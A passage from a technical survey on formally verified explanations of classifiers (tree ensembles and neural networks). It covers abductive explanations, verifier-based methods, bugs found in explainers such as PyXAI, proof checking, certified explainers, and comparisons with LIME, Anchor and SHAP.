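| Dataset | Coverage: ordinary inflated, most general | Ordinary inflated: seconds | MaxSAT: seconds, timeouts | Integer program: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 9.65%, 9.85% | 0.20 | 0.65, 0 | 0.63 |
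| ann-thyroid | 2.59%, 8.94% | 0.41 | 10.28, 0 | 2.19 |
| bupa | 0.39%, 4.20% | 0.15 | 38.54, 0 | 13.02 |
| banknote | 11.84%, 24.11% | 0.12 | 266.35, 1 | 20.98 |
| appendicitis | 5.30%, 18.44% | 0.16 | 172.11, 11 | 97.23 |
| wine-recog | 1.51%, 3.49% | 0.27 | 366.51, 20 | 196.06 |

The integer programming solver, Gurobi, finished every instance, averaging about 33 seconds over all 12 datasets. Izza and colleagues still use MaxSAT to look for counterexamples, which it does well. For boosted trees, the average was below 20 seconds on 11 datasets and 84 seconds on the other.

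On half of the datasets, the most general explanations of the forests covered at least twice as much of the space on average. On the wine data, they were also shorter, using 4.3 of the 13 features instead of 11.2. The search brought almost no improvement on the iris data.

One weakness of the measure is that multiplying the shares treats the features as independent. It ranks the virginica explanation with sepal width as more general than the one with petal width, but of the 150 flowers in the Iris data, only 32 satisfy the first and 47 satisfy the second. Long petals are usually wide, so the two petal conditions overlap far more than the product suggests. Izza and colleagues offer a version that measures each range by its share of the training data, but it also multiplies the shares and gives the same ranking here. Counting the training examples that satisfy the whole explanation would avoid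 the problem, but it would need a different encoding because that count is not a sum of one weight per feature.

### Leaving out impossible inputs

The plain definition demands the same class for every combination of values, even combinations that never occur. To exclude them, we add a condition:

for all x in the input space: if x is possible and xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

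In the toy loan example, the introduction's rule that nobody has a clean repayment record (x3) without a steady income (x2) becomes one more hard clause, (not x3 or x2). This clause excludes the refused applicant (0,0,1), so the explanation {x2, x3} for the approved applicant (1,1,1) shrinks to {x3}.

The deletion loop still works, because adding features to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient. Cooper and Amgoud (2023) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that every plain explanation contains an explanation under the constraints, so adding constraints never makes the shortest explanation longer.

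But constraints can also create redundant explanations. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier accepts anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, each of the two features is an explanation, but pregnancy is redundant if only women can be pregnant. There can be a huge number of redundant explanations. Suppose a classifier uses only one of 21 yes-or-no features, and that feature is always 1 exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are. If all 21 are 1, the decision has one useful explanation and 184,756 others, each made up of ten features that the classifier doesn't use.

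Cooper and Amgoud therefore keep an explanation only if no other explanation covers all the same possible inputs plus others. In both examples, this leaves only the useful explanation. They also prove that such explanations are much harder to compute. A program must show that a set is sufficient and also that no competing explanation has strictly wider coverage.

The constraints may come from an expert or from data, and a rule learned from data may be false. In the Iris data, 47 of the 48 flowers with a petal width of at least 1.7 also have a petal length of at least 4.75. If the 48th flower were missing from the training sample, a program could learn that all flowers with petals this wide have petals at least this long. Under this rule, a petal width of at least 1.7 would guarantee that the model predicts virginica. But the missing flower has a petal width of 1.7 and a petal length of 4.5,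 and the model classifies it as versicolor.

With constraints, the proof covers only inputs that satisfy them. One precaution is to pass each constraint to the solver as a separate assumption. The unsatisfiable core then shows which constraints the proof used, and an expert has to check only those.

### Only inputs near the instance

Neither ranges nor constraints solve the main problem with neural networks, which is that the solver takes too long. In a talk at the SAT 2026 conference, Marques-Silva said that there had been "no observable improvements" in plain abductive explanations of neural networks since the first experiments, published in 2019. Those networks had 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Most later work uses a weaker definition that considers only inputs within a distance ε of the instance:

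for all x in the input space: if ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε and xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

The distance ‖x − v‖ is usually the largest change in any single feature, so the features need to be on comparable scales, as the pixels of an image are.

This condition holds exactly when no change of up to ε in the features outside X alters the class. Researchers call this property *local robustness* and had already built programs to verify it for neural networks. Such a verifier can therefore replace the SAT or MILP solver in the deletion loop.

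A verifier works with bounds on the output of each neuron. For the same three-feature network with input (1, 1, 3) and ε = 1, x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 2, and x₃ lies between 2 and 4. The first neuron outputs at least 2 and the second outputs 0, so the class is always 1 and the explanation is empty. With ε = 1.5, the first neuron can output as little as 1.5 and the second as much as 1. Four times 1 is more than 1.5, so the bounds no longer prove robustness, and the input (0, 2.5, 1.5) is an actual counterexample. If x₁ is fixed at 1, the first neuron outputs at least 3.5 and the second outputs 0, so {x₁} is sufficient. The plain definition, which covers the whole domain, requires two features.

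In larger networks the bounds are often too loose, because the worst cases for different neurons may require different inputs. The verifier then splits the problem into parts and computes tighter bounds for each. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes a linear lower bound for the quantity that must stay positive, such as the predicted class's lead over a rival. If the minimum of that bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits the region and tries again, processing tens of thousands of parts in parallel on a graphics processor.

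*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the problem is still NP-hard but that verifiers have improved rapidly. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The new methods have therefore not entirely replaced the encoding used in 2019.

### How large the networks can be

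De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report that computing minimal explanations of this kind had been difficult beyond networks with tens of ReLU neurons or inputs with few features. Their program, FaVeX, reuses the splits from earlier queries and switches between testing features in batches and testing them one at a time. They applied it to networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, including one with about 230,000 that recognises handwritten digits.

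At that size, many queries time out. The usual rule is to keep a feature when its query times out, which is safe but gives long explanations. For one digit, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, the explanation covered so much of the image that De Palma and colleagues call it too coarse to be meaningful.

They therefore propose to keep two lists, one for features with a counterexample and another for features that timed out. Later tests let the timed-out features vary too, which makes it easier to find counterexamples. Their example is a network with nine features:

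| Rule after a timeout | Free to vary | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep the feature fixed | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 6 | 7, 9 |
| let it vary in later tests | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 8, 9 | 7 |

For the digit, the pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part of the image and suggested a recognisable change into another digit. De Palma and colleagues treat these pixels as the more important part of the explanation. However, a counterexample found under the new rule does not prove that the feature is necessary. In the nine-feature network, feature 8 has a counterexample only because feature 7 may also change. If 7 stays fixed, 8 can vary without changing the prediction, as the first row shows. The two lists together still form a sufficient set, but it may not be minimal.

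*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once instead of testing them in sequence. It isn't safe to test each pixel separately and then free all those that pass. For the toy applicant (1,1,1), changing any one feature leaves the loan approved, but changing all three leads to refusal.

Their method instead uses the verifier's bounds to limit the combined effect of changing several pixels. Suppose the bounds show that a rival class trails by at least 5 at the instance, and that three pixels can raise its score by at most 2, 2 and 4. The first two can vary together, since they add at most 4. With one rival, adding pixels in order of effect, smallest first, until the limit is reached gives the largest safe group, as it did for linear classifiers. With several rivals, the group must stay within the limit for each one, so choosing the pixels becomes a knapsack problem.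 The program then computes new bounds for the smaller problem, repeats the step and tests the remaining pixels individually.

The resulting explanation is sufficient for the real network, because the bounds never underestimate a rival class's score. It may include pixels that an exact method would drop, so Boumazouza and colleagues add an optional exact step at the end. They report smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+, until then the leading method for neural networks. They also produced what they say are the first explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, using small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

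A user may care about only one mistake. For a self-driving car, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is much worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a program that lets the user choose the rival class. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the two classes. It then uses binary search to find the longest initial part of this list that can vary by up to ε without making the rival class win. For n pixels, the search takes about log₂ n verifier calls.

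The pixels listed in the output may change while all the others stay fixed, which is almost the opposite of an abductive explanation. The proof also doesn't rule out a change to some third class.

### What a nearby explanation leaves out

An explanation restricted to inputs within distance ε does not apply to inputs further away, even if they share all the feature values in the explanation. A smaller ε usually gives a shorter explanation, so an explanation may be short only because ε was small.

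When only nearby inputs are considered, an explanation can lose all its features. In the Iris example, if no measurement may change by more than 0.2 cm, the model still classifies the flower with petal length 1.4 cm as setosa and the one with petal length 5.5 cm as virginica. Both explanations are therefore empty, meaning they contain no features. They prove that each prediction is stable within that limit, but they don't explain why the model classifies the two flowers differently.

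Nearby explanations can also contradict each other, which plain abductive explanations cannot. A bank could give Bessie and Clive the same feature values as sufficient reasons for opposite decisions, provided that no possible applicant is within ε of both of them.

### Probably the same class

Instead of restricting the inputs, a user can accept some exceptions. A *probabilistic* explanation requires the prediction to stay the same with at least a chosen probability δ:

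Pr( κ(x) = κ(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X ) ≥ δ

When δ = 1 and every input has a nonzero probability, this is the plain definition. A lower δ can shorten the explanation. Three of the four toy applicants with a clean record get the loan, so if all eight applicants are equally likely, the probability of approval given a clean record is 0.75. With δ = 0.75, the clean record therefore explains the approval of (1,1,1) without the steady income.

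The drawback, which Marques-Silva mentions, is that adding a feature to a sufficient set can now make it insufficient. Take the approved applicant (1,0,0), who has collateral but no steady income or clean record, and let δ = 0.6:

| Features held at their values | Matching applicants approved | Probability | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | yes |
| x2 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | no |
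| x2, x3 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | no |
| x1 | 4 of 4 | 1 | yes |

The empty set is sufficient because most applicants get the loan. Adding "no steady income" lowers the probability of approval.

The deletion loop can now return a set that is not minimal. If it tests the features in the order x1, x2, x3, it keeps x1 because {x2, x3} is not sufficient. It then drops x2 and x3 and returns {x1}, even though the empty set is sufficient. This could not happen in the plain case, because the counterexample that showed x1 was needed would still be valid after the other features were dropped. Here, x1 was kept because a probability was too low, and that probability rose from 0.5 to 0.625 when x2 and x3 were also free to vary.

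Another pass over the features would remove x1 in this example, but in general, removing one feature at a time no longer proves that a set is minimal. A much smaller subset may be sufficient even if every set between it and the current one fails. QuickXplain and the other faster extraction methods rely on the same property, so they no longer guarantee a minimal set either.

The test also becomes harder, because one counterexample disproves plain sufficiency, while computing a probability requires counting all the counterexamples, or at least estimating their number. A compiled model can make this feasible, since counting is fast on a decision diagram or d-DNNF. The probability still depends on the assumed distribution. If applicants with collateral are rare, weighting all eight combinations equally overstates the approval rate.

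### Explanations from a sample

A program can also check sufficiency on just a sample, such as the training data. A set of features is then sufficient if every example in the sample that matches the instance on those features has the same class as the instance. This check takes one pass through the data and needs no solver or knowledge of the model's internals, so it works for models of any size.

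Cooper and Amgoud show that sampling greatly reduces the worst-case complexity of their explanations under constraints. But it also loses what they call a kind of global coherence, so explanations of different decisions may conflict. Suppose the sample contains only two loan applicants, (1,1,0), who was approved, and (0,0,1), who was refused. In this sample, a steady income is sufficient for approval and a clean repayment record is sufficient for refusal, so an applicant with both would have to be both approved and refused.

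## Checking that the explainer is right

A solver's proof about a formula applies to the model only if the formula describes the model correctly. The translation program can encode the model incorrectly, and the solver can have bugs. Marques-Silva concedes that the formal guarantees matter only if researchers can check the explainers for bugs.

### How a formula can differ from the model

The formula can easily get ties wrong. Suppose a forest has two trees, one of which votes to approve a loan if x1 is 1 and the other if x2 is 1, and the model refuses when the votes are equal. It then approves only the applicant (1,1), and the explanation is {x1, x2}. If the formula instead approves on a tie, a counterexample needs two votes to refuse. With x1 fixed at 1 there can be at most one, so the solver correctly proves that {x1} is sufficient for the formula, even though it is not sufficient for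 the real model, which refuses (1,0).

The opposite mistake is less serious. If the model approves on a tie but the formula refuses, the explainer returns {x1, x2}, which is sufficient but redundant because either feature alone would be enough. In general, allowing too many counterexamples makes explanations longer, but missing real ones can make them false. Anyone who encodes a model without knowing its tie rule should therefore count ties as counterexamples.

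Confusing "less than" with "at most" affects only values exactly on a threshold. Two of the 150 Iris flowers have a petal width of exactly 1.7, which is a threshold in the boosted-tree model. Suppose an encoder writes "at most 1.7" where XGBoost tests "less than 1.7", and the explainer is given a flower with sepal width 3.0, petal length 5.0 and petal width 1.7. The model and the faulty formula both predict virginica for this flower. But when the explainer tries to free sepal width, the solver returns a counterexample at 2.5, where versicolor wins by 0.24801 to 0.16249 in the formula. In the real model, virginica wins there by 0.72452 to −0.30277. The explainer therefore misses the explanation consisting of only petal length and petal width.

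Arithmetic can also differ. Computers usually store decimals approximately and round after each addition, so in standard 64-bit arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. A class with leaf scores of 0.1 and 0.2 then beats another class with a single score of 0.3, although they tie in exact arithmetic.

A safety margin solves this for boosted trees. Suppose each class has 50 trees with scores between −0.5 and 0.5, and the model adds them in 32-bit arithmetic. The usual bound on the rounding error of a sum is the number of additions, times 2⁻²⁴, times the sum of the absolute values. Here that is 49 × 2⁻²⁴ × 25, or about 0.00007 per class. If the explainer accepts a set only when every other class scores more than 0.00015 below the predicted class, the explanation also holds for the rounded totals. The encoder has to use the scores stored in the model rather than those printed in a diagram.

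When the classifier is a neural network, the solver may also introduce rounding errors. Most MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic and allow small constraint violations, so a result that no counterexample exists is weaker than a proof in exact arithmetic.

A mismatch in the voting rule is harder to notice, because majority voting and scikit-learn's averaged probabilities usually give the same class. If an explainer counts votes for a forest that averages probabilities, its proof can be correct for majority voting but may not hold for the forest in use. Deliberately rounding the scores to save time also changes the model that the proof covers.

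### The PyXAI study and the reply

PyXAI is a Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, including models trained with scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM. In *PyXAI* (2024), Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues call its explanations faithful, meaning that they reflect the model's exact behaviour. In November 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the library in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*. They checked its explanations against the standard definitions, and counted sets of features that were not sufficient separately from sets that were sufficient but redundant. They also checked contrastive explanations for redundancy.

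The PyXAI team's reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, confirmed that PyXAI had handled ties incorrectly in random forests with two classes, which sometimes led to wrong explanations. The team fixed this in a new release. They conclude from the study's figures that such cases are not very frequent, and expect them to be rarer still in forests with more trees. With two classes, a forest with an odd number of trees can't tie, so in older releases the bug affects only forests with an even number.

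The team acknowledged many other discrepancies and attributed most of them to a different definition. PyXAI builds its explanations from the conditions that the trees test, such as "A > 5", rather than the instance's exact values. It can also use a *domain theory*, a set of clauses that relate the conditions to each other. For example, anyone aged at least 21 is also at least 18.

Their example has a number A and a yes-or-no feature B. The class is positive when this formula is true:

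((A > 5) and not (A > 30)) or ((A > 5) and not B)

The instance has A = 25 and B = 0. Under the standard definition, A = 25 is enough, because it makes the first half true whatever B is. B = 0 is not enough, since A could be 3. The only abductive explanation is therefore {A}. In terms of conditions, there are two explanations, and neither contains a condition that could go:

| | Exact feature values | Conditions in the model |
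|---|---|---|
| Abductive | A = 25 | A > 5 and A ≤ 30; or A > 5 and B = 0 |
| Contrastive | change A | change to A ≤ 5; or to A > 30 and B = 1 |

The study reduces each explanation to the set of features it mentions, so "A > 5 and B = 0" becomes {A, B}. Since {A} is sufficient, the study counts this explanation as redundant.

PyXAI's team argue that the longer explanation can still be useful. Suppose a model decides whether a patient may have a drug, where A is the patient's age and B records whether they are vaccinated. A doctor may see nothing wrong with giving the drug to a 25-year-old. But if the drug is unsuitable for children, "A > 5 and B = 0" reveals a mistake in the model, because it also covers a six-year-old. The contrastive explanation "change A" is even less informative, since changing the age to 26 would not change the prediction. The conditions show which changes would work,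 including a more realistic one, being over 30 and vaccinated.

The example is convincing. Widening A = 25 into a value range gives "A > 5 and A ≤ 30", but not the explanation that mentions B. If ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the range covers 25% of the possible inputs and the explanation that mentions B covers 47.5%. The supposedly redundant explanation is therefore better by the coverage measure that Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva had themselves used to find the most general explanations.

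But any insufficient set that the study found was an error under either definition. If a set of conditions forces the prediction, then so does fixing the features they mention at their values in the instance, because those values make all the conditions true. An explanation that is correct in PyXAI's terms is therefore always a sufficient set in the standard sense, although it may not be minimal.

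Without the domain theory, the program can produce wrong contrastive explanations. Suppose a model says yes when C is true and either "A > 5" or "A ≤ 30" holds. Every number meets at least one of the two conditions on A, so only changing C can change the prediction. For an instance with A = 40 and C true, a solver without the theory can make "A > 5" false while keeping "A ≤ 30" false. The formula then gives a no, and the program wrongly reports that changing A can change the prediction.

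The study reported that PyXAI gave a wrong contrastive explanation for a random forest, based on the condition x1 > 6.5. According to PyXAI's team, the library returns the correct explanation, x7 > 0.411, when it uses the theory. They say that using the theory also removes the study's wrong example for boosted trees. But Audemard and colleagues describe the theory as optional and list avoiding impossible contrastive explanations among its benefits, so a user who leaves it off can still get a false explanation.

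The study was right about the tie rule and about what the library can return without a theory. The reply shows that a redundant feature in the study's sense need not be a bug, but one small example cannot show that this explains every redundant explanation in the experiments. Repeating the study with conditions instead of features would settle that. The disagreement also arose partly because the library's description cites Ignatiev and colleagues' original paper for the term "abductive explanation" without mentioning that the library defines it differently. The library also offers faster kinds of explanation that may be redundant by design, so a test for minimality has to exclude them.

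### Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs

We can confirm that an abductive explanation has no redundant features just by running the model. For the toy loan classifier and the explanation {x2, x3}, the applicants 001 and 010 show that neither feature can be dropped. We can check that the real classifier rejects both applicants, and this check is valid even if the formula or solver that produced them was wrong.

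An explanation is sufficient if every input that matches it gets the same prediction. One counterexample refutes this, but confirming it by running the model requires testing every matching input. Suppose an explanation leaves 20 binary features free, and only one of their 1,048,576 combinations changes the prediction. A hundred thousand random trials would have about a 9% chance of finding that combination.

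In the two-tree forest with the wrong tie rule, an explanation passes the check for necessity but fails the check for sufficiency. For the applicant (1,1), the explainer returns {x1} and gives (0,0) as the counterexample showing that x1 is needed. The real model refuses (0,0), so the necessity check passes, even though {x1} is not sufficient.

For a contrastive explanation, a single altered input confirms that changing the listed features can change the prediction, but showing that no smaller set of features would be enough requires a proof.

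Developers of other verification tools have the same difficulty. *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* describes how Regehr and Livinskii test Alive2, a program that checks whether a compiler's optimisations preserve the meaning of code. False alarms are fairly easy to find, because the testers can examine every error Alive2 reports. Missed alarms are much harder to find, because the testers first need pairs of functions that behave differently. They generate a random function, change it slightly, run both versions and discard the pair if both behave the same.

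The same method can test an explainer. We can change a few features of an instance at random, run the model, and keep only the changes that alter the predicted class. The unchanged features are not sufficient for the original class, because the altered input shares them but gets a different class. An explainer that accepts them as sufficient has a bug. In the two-tree forest, changing (1,1) to (1,0) turns approval into refusal, so an explainer that accepts {x1} as sufficient fails the test.

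### A checking procedure

These checks are best done in the following order, since the early ones are cheap and catch most translation errors:

1. Compare the formula with the model. For each test input, fix all the features in the formula and see whether it gives the model's class. Include training examples, random inputs, ties, and values exactly at a threshold and just below it.
2. Test the explainer on sets that are known to be insufficient, obtained by random changes as above.
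3. For each feature in the explanation, take the counterexample that made the explainer keep it. Check that it agrees with the instance on all the other features in the explanation, then run the original model on it. The class must change.
4. Confirm that the final set is sufficient with a second solver or a checked proof.

For the boosted-tree model of the Iris data, the first step can be exhaustive. Petal length has four thresholds, so it needs eight values, one at each threshold and one just below each. Sepal width and petal width need two values each. These 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 inputs cover all 20 boxes and both sides of every threshold. A forest of 100 trees has far too many boxes for this, so the comparison can only cover a sample of inputs.

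The third step can expose a faulty formula even when the explanation is correct. For the flower with petal width 1.7, the explainer with the mix-up between "at most" and "less than" returns petal length and sepal width, which is a correct abductive explanation. But the counterexample it found for sepal width has petal length 5.0, sepal width 2.5 and petal width 1.7. The real model still predicts virginica for that flower, so the formula is wrong.

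If the second solver in the last step gets the same clauses as the first, agreement is evidence against a solver bug but not against a translation error, because both solvers would give the same wrong answer. A separately written encoding is a stronger test. For a boosted-tree model, one could check a MaxSAT result with an SMT encoding that adds up the scores directly, preferably written by someone who has not seen the code for the MaxSAT encoding.

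When a check fails, a smaller model makes the cause easier to find. A script can remove trees one at a time, leaving each one out if the mismatch persists, as the deletion loop does with features.

### Solvers that log proofs

*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calls certified answers a hallmark of automated reasoning. When a modern SAT solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can write out a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. The proof is mostly a list of the clauses the solver learned. To check a clause, the program assumes it is false and applies unit propagation. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause follows from the earlier ones.

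Take four clauses that cannot all be true together:

(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b), (not a or not b)

The proof needs one learned clause, (a). If a is false, the first clause requires b to be true and the second requires it to be false, so the checker accepts (a). Now a must be true, but then the third clause requires b to be true and the fourth requires it to be false. This contradiction depends on no assumptions, so the proof is complete. The checker does no searching, and can be small enough for its developers to verify formally.

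A MaxSAT solver's assignment is easy to check and shows that a certain cost is achievable, but showing that no lower cost is possible requires a proof. The sufficiency test only needs a proof that the minimum cost exceeds the ceiling. In the comparison of virginica with setosa for the flower with petal length 1.4, that proof consists of two cores and one addition. A petal length below 2.45 contradicts the soft clause R11, with weight 0.72452, and the soft clause "not R1", with weight 0.72284. Both contradictions follow by unit propagation. The cores share no soft clause, so their weights can be added, and the sum of 1.44736 exceeds the ceiling of 1.30228, which proves that virginica cannot win.

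Later cores often overlap or contain the new clauses that replaced earlier ones, so a checker cannot simply add their weights. Proof formats for core-guided MaxSAT therefore use inequalities between weighted sums, which let the checker confirm each increase in the lower bound on the total weight of violated soft clauses.

Writing a proof usually adds little to the solving time, but the file can become very large, and checking it may take as long as solving the problem or longer. This overhead stays low for explanations because only the final set of features needs a proof of sufficiency. The deletion loop can run without logging, and the program can then repeat one test from scratch with logging on. For a forest with 60 features, that means one logged test after 60 ordinary ones. A boosted-tree model with 11 classes needs ten proofs, one per rival class, however many features the loop tested.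 The counterexamples already show that the set is minimal, and checking them takes one run of the model per feature kept.

A checked proof rules out errors in the solver's result, but not in the encoding. If the clauses contain the wrong tie rule, the checker will accept a proof of the false claim that {x1} is sufficient in the two-tree forest.

### Certified explainers

The alternative is to prove the explainer correct once, before using it. Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, did this for monotonic classifiers with the proof assistant Coq, software for writing and checking mathematical proofs. They proved that the known algorithms are correct for these classifiers and for a larger family they call stable classifiers. They then extracted a program from the proofs and used it to compute explanations, and they report that the approach scales.

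Monotonic classifiers are a sensible place to start because their explainer only has to run the model at each feature's lowest and highest values. It uses no formula or solver, so there is no encoding to get wrong and no proof to log or check for each explanation.

The guarantee still depends on the classifier being monotonic. Suppose a model has one feature with the values 0, 1 and 2, and predicts yes for 0 and 2 but no for 1. The explainer runs the model at 0 and 2, gets yes both times, and so would free the feature, although setting it to 1 changes the prediction. The proof of the algorithm is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this model.

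*Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) extends the work from computing single explanations to listing them, again for monotonic classifiers. A certified explainer for random forests is still under construction. Its developer, rozlynd, plans in *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer* to define the algorithm and prove it correct in Coq, using the definitions of Izza and Marques-Silva. So far the extracted program can evaluate a forest but not explain its predictions. It uses hardware floating-point numbers, which is a good choice because a proof about exact arithmetic wouldn't cover the rounding that occurs in the real forest.

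A certified explainer still depends on other software. *Certified* means that Coq has checked the proof of the algorithm, but a translator has to turn the algorithm into a language such as OCaml, and a compiler has to turn that into a program. *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* lists the translator, the compiler and Coq's core as parts that users have to trust, and presents a new translator verified in Coq. Users also have to trust any ordinary code they connect to the extracted program, such as a loader that reads a trained model from a file. A loader that reads "at most" as "less than" would bring back the threshold error without affecting the proof.

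## How the guarantees compare with LIME, Anchor and SHAP

LIME and SHAP are *feature attribution* methods, which give each feature a score for its importance. Anchor returns a set of feature values instead of scores, so its output is easier to compare with an abductive explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 71% had used a feature attribution method. The most common reasons for choosing a method were ease of implementation or good documentation (53%) and popularity (47%). Only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind the method.

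### What each method computes

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016. The program makes many altered copies of the instance, runs the model on them and fits a simpler model, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the results. Copies closer to the instance count more in the fit. The simpler model's weights are the explanation, and the only claim is that this model approximates the original near the instance.

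If all eight applicants count equally, the weighted sum that best fits the toy loan classifier, x1 or (x2 and x3), is

0.75 × x1 + 0.25 × x2 + 0.25 × x3

The weighted sum correctly gives collateral the largest weight. But it scores applicant (0,1,1), whom the classifier approves, at 0.5, halfway between refusal and approval. A weighted sum can't represent that income and record are enough only together.

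The same three researchers followed with Anchor in 2018. It searches for a short rule with high *precision*, the share of matching inputs that get the same class as the instance. It estimates precision by sampling, accepts a rule if the estimate is high enough (95% by default) and prefers rules that cover many inputs. By definition, changes to the other features "do not matter" when an anchor holds, but the test tolerates some exceptions. Anchors are therefore close to the probabilistic explanations described earlier, except that the probability is estimated instead of computed.

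For the toy applicant (1,1,1), the best anchor is x1, which has a precision of 100% and covers half of all applicants. But a rule can meet Anchor's precision threshold and still have an exception. The boosted-tree model classifies 47 of the 48 Iris flowers with a petal width of at least 1.7 as virginica, so this condition alone has a precision of 98% on the dataset. The formal explanation adds "petal length at least 4.75" and has no exceptions.

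SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players. For a set S of features, let φ(S) be the model's average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on S. If we fix the features one at a time, each step changes this average, and a feature's score is the change it makes, averaged over all possible orders. With n features, the score of feature i is

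Sc(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ φ(S with i) − φ(S) ]

SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the instance and its average output. Exact scores are hard to compute for most models, so the SHAP tool usually estimates them from samples.

If the eight toy applicants are equally likely, the average output is 5/8. For (1,1,1), fixing x1 raises the average by 3/8 if x1 comes first in the order, by 1/4 if it comes second and by nothing if it comes last, because income and record already guarantee approval. The score of x1 is the average of these three numbers, 5/24. The same calculation gives 2/24 each for x2 and x3. The scores add up to 9/24, the difference between the applicant's output of 1 and the average of 5/8.

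An abductive explanation instead comes with a proof that its features are sufficient for the prediction and that none is redundant. The proof does not establish causation, or that the model is fair or accurate. For example, the explanation {x1} does not show that collateral makes people repay their loans, and an explanation that omits age does not show that the model ignores age.

### Checking heuristic explanations with a solver

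A solver can test any explanation that names a set of features, whichever program produced it. Ignatiev reports such a test for boosted-tree models on five datasets. The researchers computed an explanation for every distinct instance with each of LIME, Anchor and SHAP, converting LIME and SHAP scores into a set of selected features. If the solver found an input that matched the instance on the selected features but that the model put in a different class, they counted the explanation as incorrect. Otherwise, they checked whether it contained redundant features.

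| Dataset | Instances | Incorrect: Anchor, LIME, SHAP | Sufficient and minimal: Anchor, LIME, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5%, 61.3%, 70.7% | 17.9%, 30.8%, 19.1% |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0%, 24.0%, 17.0% | 97.0%, 75.6%, 80.5% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4%, 94.1%, 85.9% | 0.2%, 1.3%, 6.2% |
| compas | 778 | 84.4%, 71.9%, 60.4% | 13.9%, 7.5%, 11.8% |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7%, 85.3%, 63.0% | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.0% |

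This is the source of a figure in the paper that introduced Clive and Bessie, the loan applicants who got the same reasons for opposite decisions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev write there that similar situations occurred with a frequency of up to 99.7%. That figure is only for Anchor on the German credit data, where 997 of 1,000 explanations failed the test.

The solver showed only that, for each of the 997 explanations, at least one possible input matches the explanation but gets the other class. That input may not describe a real or even realistic applicant, and nobody checked whether a second applicant had received the same explanation. An explanation fails if even one of millions of matching inputs is an exception, whereas Anchor is designed to accept rules with a few exceptions. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Anchor's rules are wrong for 99.7% of applicants. On the lending data,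 97% of Anchor's explanations were sufficient and minimal.

Some exceptions to Anchor's rules do occur in the dataset, though. In the zoo data, Anchor explained the pit viper's classification as a reptile with the rule no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The rule leaves out the tail, and the toad's lack of one raises the amphibian total to 0.008, above the reptile total of −0.044.

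*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that heuristic explanations did better on average when constraints learned from the data were used to exclude unrealistic inputs. Marques-Silva still considers them unlikely to make AI more trustworthy.

A fairer test of Anchor is to measure how many exceptions its rules have. Nina Narodytska and colleagues did this in 2019 for binarized neural networks, using a program that estimates the number of solutions of a formula. They chose instances for which Anchor put its precision at about 0.99. Ignatiev gives the averages over 300 samples:

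| Dataset | Anchor's estimate | Precision over all inputs | Precision near the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| recidivism | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| lending | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

On the adult data, the model assigned about a third of all matching inputs to another class. The counting program's results are guaranteed only to within 80%, although its errors are usually far smaller. Part of the gap may also arise because Anchor samples inputs from a distribution based on the data, while the counter weights all inputs equally. Still, these results are more damaging to Anchor than the 99.7% figure, because Anchor is presented as a high-precision method. Both tests come from researchers who build formal explainers themselves, but anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it.

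### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

Turning SHAP scores into a set of features is a somewhat artificial test, since SHAP isn't meant to find sufficient sets. Marques-Silva has a more direct objection, which applies even to exact Shapley scores. A feature that appears in no abductive explanation of a decision, and is therefore irrelevant in the sense defined earlier, can score higher than the features that do appear.

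His example is a classifier with four yes-or-no features. It returns 1 when x4 is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. The instance (1,1,1,1) gets class 0 because x1, x2 and x3 are all 1. Changing only x4 leaves the class at 0, but changing any one of the other three gives class 1. The only abductive explanation is therefore {x1, x2, x3}.

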